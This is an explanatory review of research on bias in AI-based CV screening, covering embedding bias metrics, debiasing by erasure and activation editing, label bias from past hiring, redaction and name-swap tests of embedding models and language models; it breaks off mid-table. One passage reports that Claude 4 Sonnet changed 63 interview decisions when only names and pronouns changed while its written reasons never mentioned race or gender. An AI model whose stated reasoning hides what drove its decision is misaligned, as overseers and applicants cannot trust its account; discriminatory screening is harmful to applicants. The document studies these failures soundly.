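Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether an embedding's WEAT score predicts bias in an application that uses it. They took embeddings from two algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and made some more biased and others less. They then used each embedding in a system for detecting hate speech or for coreference, which means working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. In total, they trained hundreds of models in English and Spanish.

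WEAT scores did not reliably predict how fair applications were. For coreference, fairness improved with the score to a moderate degree with word2vec, but not with fastText. For hate speech, most comparisons showed no correlation, and in a few the application became less fair as the WEAT score improved.

Part of the problem is that the two measurements often concern different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference, but remained weak or absent for hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero left a difference of about 0.1 between groups in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) made the opposite change. It took a bias score that had correlated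 strongly with application bias and measured it on a different dataset from the application's. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025).

The strongest recent evidence for a link comes from *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), which studied four language models given instructions in a prompt instead of further training. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often a model linked the occupation with "he" than with "she", once from the model's next-word probabilities and once from its answers to multiple-choice questions. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

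That is a much closer link than in the earlier work, but Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and the same measure both times, so the result is little evidence of whether a test on occupations and pronouns would predict a screening decision. A high correlation also doesn't establish how large the bias will be. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to about 10% when the model answered questions, while the pattern across occupations stayed much the same.

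*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight current models on Chilean surnames, some of them associated with the country's elite, and included hiring decisions. The models first had to guess from a surname alone how prestigious a person's university was and what kind of secondary school they had attended. They did this by dividing 100 points of probability among the options. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high status 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones.

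The models then scored 192 invented profiles for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed. For five of the eight models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference between elite and common surnames was within 0.1 standard deviations of zero. The other three showed no consistent preference for elite names. The strength of the association and the effect on decisions correlated at only 0.20 (p = 0.633). Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and surnames may have less effect in tidy profiles with four kinds of relevant evidence than in real CVs. Still, Gemini's results show that a strong association in a model can have almost no effect on its decisions.

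These experiments suggest that a bias score is informative when it measures something close to the decision being audited, and then an auditor may as well test the decision directly.

### Equal averages, unequal shortlists

An embedding can produce unequal selection rates even if a linear probe can't detect a candidate's group from it. After linear erasure, the groups have the same average on any linear score. But a shortlist takes the top-ranked candidates, so selection rates also depend on how widely each group's scores are spread.

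Suppose the scores in two groups are normally distributed around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 1.2 in the second. A cut-off of 2 is two standard deviations above the average in the first group but only 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 in the second. About 2.3% of the first group and 4.8% of the second score above it, so the impact ratio is about 0.48.

| Cut-off | First group passed | Second group passed | Impact ratio |
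|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 20.2% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.22 |

The same scores give equal selection rates when the employer passes half the applicants, but fail the four-fifths rule badly when it passes only a few. An embedding that was fully independent of group membership would avoid this, because the whole distribution of scores would be the same in both groups.

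Average cosine similarity scores can also differ between groups whose average embeddings are equal, because cosine similarity divides by the length of each CV's embedding, which is a nonlinear step. Suppose the job advertisement's embedding is (1, 0). Two applicants from group A have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two from group B have (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both groups average (1, 0), so linear erasure changes nothing. Every applicant's dot product with the advertisement is 1. But the embeddings have length √2 in group A and √10 in group B, so the cosine scores are 0.71 for both applicants in A and 0.32 for both in B, which ranks everyone in A above everyone in B.

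A developer could avoid this problem by scaling all the embeddings to the same length, applying the erasure, and then ranking by the plain product without dividing by length again. The average scores would match, though the spreads might still differ.

### Why no embedding can be fair for every vacancy

A vendor may want to debias an embedding once and sell it for every kind of job. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that no useful embedding can come with a guarantee of equal selection rates for every later use. The argument takes three steps:

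1. An embedding is useful for screening only if a tool can use it to pass some people and reject others.
2. Any such tool passes somebody in one group and rejects somebody in the other. Take a person the tool passes, say a woman. If it rejects any man, those two are the pair. If it rejects no men, then it must reject some woman, and she and any man are the pair. If the first person was a man, the same reasoning works with the sexes swapped.
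3. Now imagine a vacancy that attracts only people with embeddings like those two. The tool passes everybody in one group and nobody in the other.

In the earlier example, the tool that rejected everybody with a career gap had an impact ratio of 0.60. If no applicant had a gap, the same tool, using the same embedding, would have a ratio of 1. Real applicant pools also differ, though never to this extreme.

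Lechner and colleagues also considered equalised odds, which requires that suitable people have the same chance of passing in every group, and that unsuitable people also have the same chance as each other across groups. Suppose the same people apply for work as nurses and as drivers, and the embedding has enough information to identify exactly who is suitable for each job. Somebody could then use the rule for drivers to choose nurses, or the rule for nurses to choose drivers. At least one of these swaps violates equalised odds, except in special cases, such as when each job suits the same share of both groups. An embedding therefore can't allow perfect accuracy on both jobs and also guarantee that every tool built on it will satisfy equalised odds.

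These proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every possible tool, including a malicious or absurd one, but they do not show that a sensible tool must be unfair. If the designer knows the applicant pool and it stays the same, an embedding can guarantee equal selection rates. *Fair Representation* (2021) concludes that, even when the task is unknown, a suitable embedding can exactly satisfy seven definitions of group fairness when they are compatible with one another, and approximately satisfy them when they conflict. The difficulty for an employer is that the next vacancy may attract different people from those in the data used for debiasing.

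### Where debiasing has helped

Some experiments have found large improvements. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used embeddings from BERT, Llama and Mistral to predict whether readers would find an answer on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange helpful. They applied a form of linear erasure to the embeddings, trained a simple classifier on them and tested it on people who were not in the training data.

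On the programming site Stack Overflow, the true positive rate gap between users with high and low reputations fell from 8.6 to 0.2 percentage points after debiasing, while accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 68.4%. The measure of the gap between countries fell from 11.5 to 3.4. Removing 50 random directions from the embeddings made little difference, so the improvement depended on which information was removed.

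A second version of the method never used the protected attribute. It removed whatever in the embedding varied with how users described themselves in their profiles, and often worked as well or better. That could matter for employers who don't record applicants' ethnicity. But a CV is largely a self-description, so removing everything that varies with it could also remove the qualifications.

The results for gender were much weaker. On SuperUser, a site about computers, the gender gap stayed at 11.6 after ordinary erasure and fell only to 10.4 with the second version. Shao and colleagues suggest that there was little gender bias to remove. That fits Stack Overflow, where the gap was 0.3, but not SuperUser, where the gap was the largest of the five they measured. The results may be weak partly because the gender labels were based on users' display names.

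Some evidence also suggests that a correction made inside a language model can survive later training. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) trained models to be less biased on one or more tasks, then trained them on another task with no further correction. This reduced bias in later tasks. The experiments included predicting occupations from short biographies.

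Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, report similar results with newer models. They trained three language models to give "women" and "men" more equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They then used the models to make predictions from datasets on credit, employment and income. Decisions became fairer in most settings, without a significant loss of accuracy. Both approaches retrain the model, which may explain why they worked better than the simple subtraction that Steed and colleagues tested.

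### Editing a model while it reads a CV

The strongest favourable evidence on hiring comes from tests of language models that make the screening decision themselves. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real IT CVs and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and included one of four instructions against discrimination in every prompt.

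With a simple prompt, the differences in interview rates between Black and white candidates, and between women and men, were close to zero. When the researchers added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the differences in the same models grew to as much as 12%. They consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

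The models' written reasons did not reveal this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a language model calculates for each piece of text at each of its layers. They ran a separate set of invented scenarios through the model and calculated the average activations for Black and white people, and for women and men. The difference between two averages, rescaled so that numbers with a wide natural spread don't dominate, gives a direction u of length 1. The edit changes each activation v to

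v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the average is 1 for women and 3 for men, b is 2, and the edit moves every activation to 2 along that direction. The researchers applied this edit for race and gender at every layer and to every text. Moving activations to the midpoint worked better than setting them to zero, which had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Because of the rescaling, the edit does not necessarily make the groups' average activations equal, so it lacks LEACE's mathematical guarantee and its effect has to be tested.

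The researchers tried the debiasing edit on four open-weight models, whose internal calculations users can inspect and change. It reduced differences in interview rates to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all.

One test removed the names from CVs and signalled race only through a college. Each CV gained a line saying the candidate was an active member of an alumni technology network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit largely removed this difference, even though the researchers had built it from a different dataset and without a college test in mind. A college can also signal prestige or region, but the edit targeted race and gender, so its effect here suggests that race accounted for much of the difference.

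The edit had side effects in some models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a percentage point in two of the models, but by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic setting, that model also accepted 67% of candidates after the edit, up from 53.5%. An employer would have to reset its standards after such a change. The experiments compared otherwise identical CVs, so they do not show how the edit would affect selection rates among real applicants, whose experience differs.

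Good results from this edit don't necessarily carry over to a debiased embedding. Karvonen and Marks edited the model's activations throughout the calculation that led to the decision, while the model was reading the CV together with the job and the employer's instructions. If a later layer picked up race again from the name of a college, the edit acted on that layer too. Debiasing a stored embedding changes one list of numbers after the model has finished reading, and a separate ranking model may then learn from any traces of race that remain. But anyone who holds a stored embedding can alter it, whereas editing activations requires access to the inside of the model, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have.

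## What happens when the screening model learns from past hiring decisions?

A screening model trained on past hiring decisions can learn the recruiters' prejudices along with their judgement. Suppose a company's recruiters have always marked women down slightly. A model will predict their decisions more accurately if it marks women down too, and anything in the embedding that reveals an applicant's sex helps it do so. Systematic error in the outcomes a model learns to predict (its labels) is called label bias.

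Employers use past decisions as labels because they rarely have anything better. MIT Sloan, a business school, describes a Fortune 500 company that received nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months. The company rejected roughly 95% of them at the CV screen, and 10% of the candidates who passed accepted a job offer. It therefore had decisions on nearly 90,000 applications but could observe the work of only about 450 people.

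A model trained on biased hiring records can reproduce the bias or reverse it, depending on what it predicts. Suppose recruiters hire men who score at least 5 out of 10 for ability but demand at least 7 from women. A model that predicts who gets hired will learn the double standard. A model that predicts how well people perform once hired will have data only on women who cleared the higher bar, so it may predict that women perform better than men. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal. In their basic model, the more prejudiced the past decisions were against a group, the more the algorithm favours it. In the theoretical model of *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022), predicting performance is more profitable for the employer than imitating past decisions until past prejudice reaches a certain level, beyond which imitation is more profitable.

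### Adding a known bias to real applications

With real hiring records, nobody knows exactly how biased the labels are. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, therefore added bias to existing scores themselves. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. They treated these scores as the truth, then raised each man's score by a random amount averaging b points and lowered each woman's by a random amount with the same average. With b = 1, a man ends up on average two points above a woman of equal merit. They tried values of b from 0 to 2.5.

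The researchers embedded each applicant's CV, essays, reference letters and transcripts with text-embedding-3-large, a commercial OpenAI model. A linear model then learned to predict the altered scores from the embeddings and some structured data, which did not include sex or other demographic details.

The researchers used language models to produce a male and a female version of every application. The versions differed in names, pronouns, titles, words such as "daughter" or "waitress", and single-sex organisations such as sororities. The researchers measured the screening model's bias as the average score of the male versions minus the average score of the female ones.

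As b increased, women's share of the top 20% of applicants fell, reaching effectively zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the top 20% also fell, because less qualified men had replaced more qualified women.

### How much of the bias the model inherits

Isley and colleagues proved that the bias a model inherits depends on how strongly its input reveals gender. Let p be the probability that an applicant is male, judging from the embedding. The altered labels contain an extra +b on average for men and −b for women, so a model that predicts them perfectly will add

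b × p − b × (1 − p) = b(2p − 1)

to its estimate of the applicant's true score. An application that is certainly from a man gains b points, and one that is certainly from a woman loses b. If p_m is the probability for the male version of an application and p_f for the female version, swapping one for the other changes the addition by 2b(p_m − p_f). Averaged over all applicants:

bias = baseline bias + 2b × average of (p_m − p_f)

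The baseline bias is the difference between the two versions when the model learns from the true scores. In this study it was −0.67 points, so the model favoured the female versions. Swapping the versions changed the probability of being male by 91.2 percentage points on average. With b = 1, the formula gives

2 × 1 × 0.912 − 0.67 = 1.15 points

in favour of men. The two terms cancel when b is about 0.37. A test that swapped names and pronouns would then find no bias on average, even though the labels favoured men.

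The bias that the researchers measured matched the formula almost perfectly. The match is less impressive because they had added exactly the kind of label error that the formula assumes, which depends only on the applicant's sex. Real recruiters might mark women down more in some occupations than in others, or mainly when the women have children.

A linear model could also predict applicants' gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier ranks a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman, so guessing gives 50%. Embeddings of CVs alone would probably reveal less, because these applications also included three letters in which other people refer to the applicant as "he" or "she".

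### Why a model can be biased when its labels are not

The model favoured women by 0.67 points when it learned from the true scores. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings lacked some information that mattered for admission and was correlated with gender, so the model used gender in its place.

Suppose that experience in public service is worth two points, and that 60% of women and 30% of men have it. If the embedding reveals sex but not public service, the best the model can do is to add 1.2 points for every woman and 0.6 for every man. The male version of any application will then score 0.6 points lower than the female version, although the labels were fair. For a linear model, the general formula is

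bias = s · α

where s lists how far each number in the embedding moves on average when the application changes from female to male, and α lists the weights that the model gives those numbers. The bias is zero if the swap moves only numbers that the model ignores.

The study's other results support this explanation. When the researchers gave the model more information, including details of academic performance that the embeddings captured poorly, the baseline bias almost vanished.

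Missing information may also help explain the best-known failure of an automated CV screener. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on interviews with five people familiar with the project, describes a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating women fairly for technical jobs. It penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

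Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

The usual explanation is that the tool learned from a male-dominated hiring record. Isley and colleagues point out that missing information could have had the same effect. If male applicants had, say, more years of programming experience on average and the models did not capture this, the word "women's" could have served as a sign of less experience and counted against even women who had plenty. Some details in Dastin's report fit this account. The models gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing code, and often recommended unqualified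 people, with results close to random. But Dastin does not say which outcome the models predicted, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed. The difference matters when repairing such a tool, because correcting the labels won't supply missing information.

### Removing gender from the embedding

If the male and female versions of an application had the same embedding, p_m would equal p_f and the model could not inherit the added bias. This is an argument for debiased embeddings, but Isley and colleagues object that removing all gender information goes too far. If the embedding is independent of gender, any selection rule based on it alone will pass the same share of men and women, apart from chance, even if one group is better qualified.

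Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 50 places, and the best 50 applicants are 30 women and 20 men. A rule based on the independent embedding will select about 25 of each, so at least five of those 30 women will lose their places to less qualified men. The researchers add that US courts might regard this as unlawful gender balancing.

This objection applies in full only to complete independence, which linear erasure does not achieve. Isley and colleagues argue that even partial removal can move selection much closer to equal shares. That is plausible, but they left such models out of their experiments because of the theoretical objection, so the study does not show how much qualified women would lose in practice.

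Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) also tested removal in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, using FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 artificial applicant profiles that combine short biographies with invented qualifications. Each profile has a fair score and another with gender bias added. The researchers trained scoring models on BERT embeddings of the biographies combined with the qualifications. Women made up 51.4% of the top 500 candidates when the models were trained on the fair scores, and 30.6% when they were trained on the biased scores.

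The researchers then used adversarial learning, in which a second network learns to predict gender from the scoring model's internal numbers while the scoring model learns to prevent it from doing so. Women's share rose to 45.8%, although the labels were still biased. The shortlist also improved, with 83.0% of the candidates with the highest fair scores included, up from 71.2%.

These results show that removing gender can undo much of the harm from biased labels. They don't resolve the objection about better-qualified groups, because FairCVdb's fair scores are balanced between women and men by design, which makes equal shares the right result in that dataset.

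### What redaction leaves in a CV

An employer can also remove gendered terms from the text before embedding it. Isley and colleagues replaced names with placeholders, "he" and "she" with "they", and other gendered terms with neutral ones. A classifier could still predict gender from embeddings of the edited text with an AUC of 81.2%.

The researchers test for bias by swapping the names and pronouns in an application and comparing the scores. Redacted applications always pass this test, because the male and female versions become the same text and must get the same score. But if the remaining text still differs between men's and women's applications, a model trained on biased labels can use those differences to give women lower scores, and the test would not detect it.

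The evidence from real CVs is similar. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) used 709,000 CVs submitted to eight US IT firms, with each applicant's self-reported gender. Men and women often have different jobs, which would make gender easy to guess, so the researchers paired each man with a woman who had similar experience and skills and the same degree level and field of study. This left 348,000 CVs, from which they removed more and more information.

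| Removed from the CVs | Type of classifier | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Weighted word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and web links | Weighted word counts | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "waitress" and "fraternity" | Weighted word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Weighted word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a language model for long texts | 0.82 |
| The same | Averaged word embeddings | 0.68 |
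| The same | Averaged word embeddings after hard debiasing | 0.67 |

Deleting hobbies made almost no difference, and BigBird recovered much of the information that the simpler classifier had lost through the earlier deletions. Its AUC was still 0.80 among applicants for the same vacancy. The words that helped it most included "volunteered", "organized" and "collaboratively" for women, and "founded", "competed" and "aggressively" for men. An employer could hardly delete such words without damaging applicants' descriptions of their work.

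Hard debiasing reduced the AUC by only 0.01. *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring* (2022), a later paper by the same researchers, found that the features that predict an applicant's gender correlate only weakly with the embedding's gender direction, which may explain the small drop. A word can be more common on men's CVs without being masculine in the way "he" is.

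Parasurama and Sedoc also tried deleting the words that most revealed gender, from the top 100 up to the top 40,000. This lowered the gender classifier's AUC to about 0.7 before a separate model, which predicted callbacks, began to get worse. By the time gender was nearly impossible to guess, the callback model was useless. These results may still overstate how well deletion works, because the researchers didn't retrain the gender classifier after each round, and a classifier trained on the shortened CVs might have found other clues.

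Redaction can still help a great deal. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) compared redaction with adversarial learning on FairCVdb, using nine embedding models and the biased scores as labels. After redaction, a classifier could still identify gender with 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy. The highest figure was for text-embedding-3-large, the model that Isley and colleagues used. The table shows that model's results for a shortlist of 100. Its last two columns give the share of men and the share of women in the top 100 by fair score who made the shortlist.

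| Method | Impact ratio | Best men shortlisted | Best women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 0.33 | 96% | 47% |
| Adversarial learning | 0.45 | 96% | 57% |
| Redaction | 0.85 | 86% | 71% |
| Redaction and adversarial learning | 0.79 | 84% | 73% |

With all nine models, redaction alone produced a more balanced shortlist than adversarial learning alone. Adding adversarial learning to redaction improved fairness with some models and reduced it with others. Real CVs are messier than these artificial profiles and probably contain more proxies, so redaction may work less well on them.

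CVs can also reveal ethnicity after redaction. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took artificial CVs without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups in Singapore. Language models identified ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages listed. Deleting the list of languages may not be enough. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave all their artificial Australian CVs the same language entry and varied only the text about community work, activities and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. With the faintest clues, their success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%.

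However, Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on the models' screening scores. Any shared difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. Isley and colleagues' formula suggests one reason why a model can recognise a group without discriminating against it. The formula multiplies the strength of the clues by the bias in the labels, and Chen and Xiao's models hadn't been trained on any employer's past decisions. If the same models were trained on biased decisions, the clues could start to affect their scores.

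### Averaging the male and female versions

Instead of hiding gender, an employer could score every application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and use the average:

final score = w × score of male version + (1 − w) × score of female version

Changing an applicant's name and pronouns makes no difference, because the tool uses both versions and the weight w is the same for everyone.

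In Isley and colleagues' experiments, averaging generally worked better than redaction, but it still admitted substantially fewer women and a less academically prepared class than the best method did. The cause is again the missing information. In the public service example, the model added 1.2 points for women and 0.6 for men, which was correct on average for each group. Averaging with equal weights adds 0.9 for everyone, so women as a group score 0.3 points too low and men 0.3 points too high.

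The researchers describe this as an unjust penalty on women. The original model was also unfair to individuals, since it gave 1.2 points to a woman with no public service and 0.6 to a man with years of it. Averaging stops the tool from treating people differently by sex, but the employer would still have to add information about who has the experience.

### Scoring applicants on chosen criteria

The method that did best in the study specifies the information the employer wants to use instead of the information it wants to remove. Isley and colleagues worked with the programme's admissions staff to define 396 criteria: 14 for the essays, 8 for work history, 39 for the reference letters and 335 for academic record. The criteria included the clarity of the writing, seniority at work, the strength of the referee's endorsement and grades in particular courses. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5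 series scored every application on each criterion. Each application's 396 scores, which the researchers call a rubric embedding, replaced its ordinary embedding.

The model's scores hardly changed between the male and female versions of an application, so it had almost no bias on that test. At every level of label bias, the class it admitted was also the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores.

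An employer that tested these models against its own records might have rejected the best one. The models that used ordinary embeddings were better at predicting the biased scores, because they could also use gender to predict the bias. The rubric model was better at predicting the true scores, which a real employer doesn't have. High accuracy on past decisions can therefore be a sign that a model has learned the prejudice in them.

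The comparison probably favours the rubric. The "true" scores came from the programme's own structured assessment, and the researchers built the rubric with the same admissions staff, using their guidelines. An employer whose recruiters rely on vague impressions would have more trouble writing down what they look for. Most of the 396 criteria came from transcripts and another 39 from reference letters, which CVs don't normally include. The researchers note that writing a good rubric takes a lot of time and expertise, even when language models do the scoring.

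A rubric also doesn't stop biased labels from distorting how much each criterion counts. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If women do more of it and past assessors marked women down, the model may learn to undervalue it. This did not noticeably affect the share of women in their experiments, but the bias they had added was the same for all women on average. If the rubric included continuous employment, recruiters who marked women down specifically for career gaps would teach the model to penalise gaps, with the same result as in the earlier example.

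## What do controlled tests show about discrimination in automated CV screening?

Changing only the name on a CV can change how a screening model treats it, but which group benefits depends on the model and on the names the testers choose. In the most relevant test of embedding-based screening, from 2024, three embedding models mostly favoured White and male names. In another experiment, most language models released since 2024 either slightly favoured Black and female names when choosing whom to interview or had no average preference. Neither experiment used debiased embeddings, so the results show what a debiasing method may have to correct, but little about how well one would work.

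### Identical applications under different names

A correspondence test compares how applications are treated when they are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name. Real Black and White applicants may also differ in education or experience, so a difference in their success rates can have many causes. When only the name differs between applications, it must be the cause of any difference in how they are treated.

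In the best-known test of human recruiters, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with distinctively Black names and 9.7% of those with distinctively White names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger test in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the callback gap in that experiment at 1.6 percentage points within employers.

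Testers can have a screening model score the same CV under two names for the same vacancy, which shows exactly which decisions the name changed. A recruiter would notice the duplicate, so researchers testing recruiters have to compare averages over thousands of employers.

### Three embedding models and 120 names

Wilson and Caliskan tested 554 CVs against 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executives to secondary school teachers. At the top of each CV they put a first name and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. For the race test they paired each CV with 40 Black and 40 White first names, so the 20 teachers' CVs became 1,600 documents. For each teaching job description, they shortlisted the 160 documents with the highest cosine similarity to it. If names made no difference, about 80 of those would have Black names and about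 80 would have White names.

Three models and nine occupations made 27 tests. White names came out significantly ahead in 85.1% of them and Black names in 8.6%. Male names came out ahead in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest. Wilson and Caliskan also compared combinations of race and gender:

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
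|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 tests | 0 | 0 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and White men | 7 | 5 | 15 |

The disadvantage of Black men is the most consistent result. The gender result is harder to interpret because women's names came out ahead more often than men's within each race, but men's names did better when the researchers combined the races. Wilson and Caliskan don't explain this. One possible reason is that the figures measure how often a preference was significant, not how large it was.

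The size of a preference matters because even a small one can be statistically significant in a large test. There were 10,640 documents in the accountants' CV set, so each 10% shortlist held 1,064. A shortlist with 564 White names and 500 Black names would barely reach statistical significance, but its impact ratio would be 0.89, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

The significance tests also treat every document on a shortlist as separate evidence. But each CV appears 80 times under different names, so the 160 documents on a teaching shortlist could come from as few as two real CVs. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) describes an extreme case from a comparison of embedding models. An early version of the analysis pooled hundreds of millions of similarities between a few thousand biographies and produced a p-value of almost zero for a trivial difference of 0.0046.

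The three embedding models are also closely related. All are based on the same language model, Mistral-7B, and one is a further-trained version of another, so the 27 tests are better evidence about this family of models than about embeddings in general. Results differed even within the family, as every preference for Black names came from one model and every preference for female names came from another.

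### Common names and rare names

Wilson and Caliskan's result for race depended heavily on which White names they used. In the main tests, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, because that is roughly the ratio of White to Black people in the US. When the researchers repeated the tests with White names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names now came out ahead in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%.

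Frequency may therefore explain much of the apparent preference for White names. A common name appears in many more contexts in a language model's training data, and its embedding may alter the representation of the rest of the CV less. But matching names for frequency isn't straightforward. The first list of White names includes May, Hope and Grant, and the list of Black names includes Kenya, so the counts presumably include uses of these words as a month, ordinary words and a country.

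The second list comes closer to isolating race, but the first is closer to the names an employer would see. If Black applicants tend to have rarer names and the tool scores rare names lower, Black applicants lose places whether or not the model associates those names with race.

The length of the CV also mattered. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each document to a name and a job title, the share of tests with significant gender differences rose from 63% to 85.2%. All of the increase came from tests that favoured women. Black names were favoured in 33.3% of tests on the shortened documents, up from 8.6%, though White names were still favoured in 62.9%. The name makes up more of a short document, so a system that embeds a brief profile could behave differently from one that embeds the full CV.

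### Newer embedding models

Tests of newer embedding models suggest that the choice of model still matters, though they have not repeated this experiment with names. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues at Malt, a French marketplace for freelancers, created 4,019 artificial profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch. They gave 669 of these profiles a twin that differed only in gendered wording. In French, for example, a male developer is a *développeur* and a female developer is a *développeuse*.

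Controlled tests found disparities between twin CVs in languages with grammatical gender. This matters for redaction, because deleting the name from a French CV leaves the gendered job titles in place. Larger models were not systematically fairer, and models of similar size could differ markedly in fairness. The fairer models did not necessarily rank candidates less well.

ManpowerGroup, whose matching system was described earlier, has published a similar test. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) started with 100 artificial candidates for five jobs and made nine further versions of each, varying sex, age, origin, distance from work, languages and disability. The system ranked them by cosine similarity, using a version of Google's EmbeddingGemma trained on jobs and CVs. For all nine versions, changes in scores and shortlist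 membership stayed within the researchers' tolerance, though some results for rank stability and ranking quality were borderline.

This is weaker evidence about the embedding model than it seems, because ManpowerGroup's system embeds only the fields that a language model has extracted from each CV. A name or a disability may therefore never reach the embedding model. That may be a good way to build a screening tool, but the extraction step, rather than the embedding model, would then be protecting the applicant.

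The ranking also could not detect a penalty applied equally to every candidate in a group. The researchers ranked each version only against the same version of other candidates, so older women who live far away were compared only with each other. If the model took 0.02 off all their scores, their order would not change, and the same people would make the shortlist. Only the direct comparison of scores could detect the penalty. Most versions also changed several characteristics at once, so a penalty for age could cancel a bonus for languages.

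Further training can change an embedding model's bias, but the evidence is unstable. Yadav compared versions of the E5 embedding model on the biographies used in earlier sections. One common training method made the embeddings of women's and men's biographies within an occupation less similar, which suggests more bias. This result weakened or reversed when Yadav first removed features that all the embeddings shared.

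### Fourteen language models say yes or no

Gao and colleagues tested language models that make the screening decision themselves. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview.

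The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of 12 later models, ten favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points and two had no significant gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a separate test by David Rozado in which nearly all of 22 language models favoured women across 70 professions.

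Here are six of the models that Gao and colleagues tested. The fourth column gives the share of Black and White pairs in which one candidate got a yes and the other a no.

| Model | Year | Race gap (points) | Pairs with different answers | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 2.12 for White names | 5.8% | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | Not significant | 9.5% | 5.80 for women |
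| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 15.2% | 0.84 for women |
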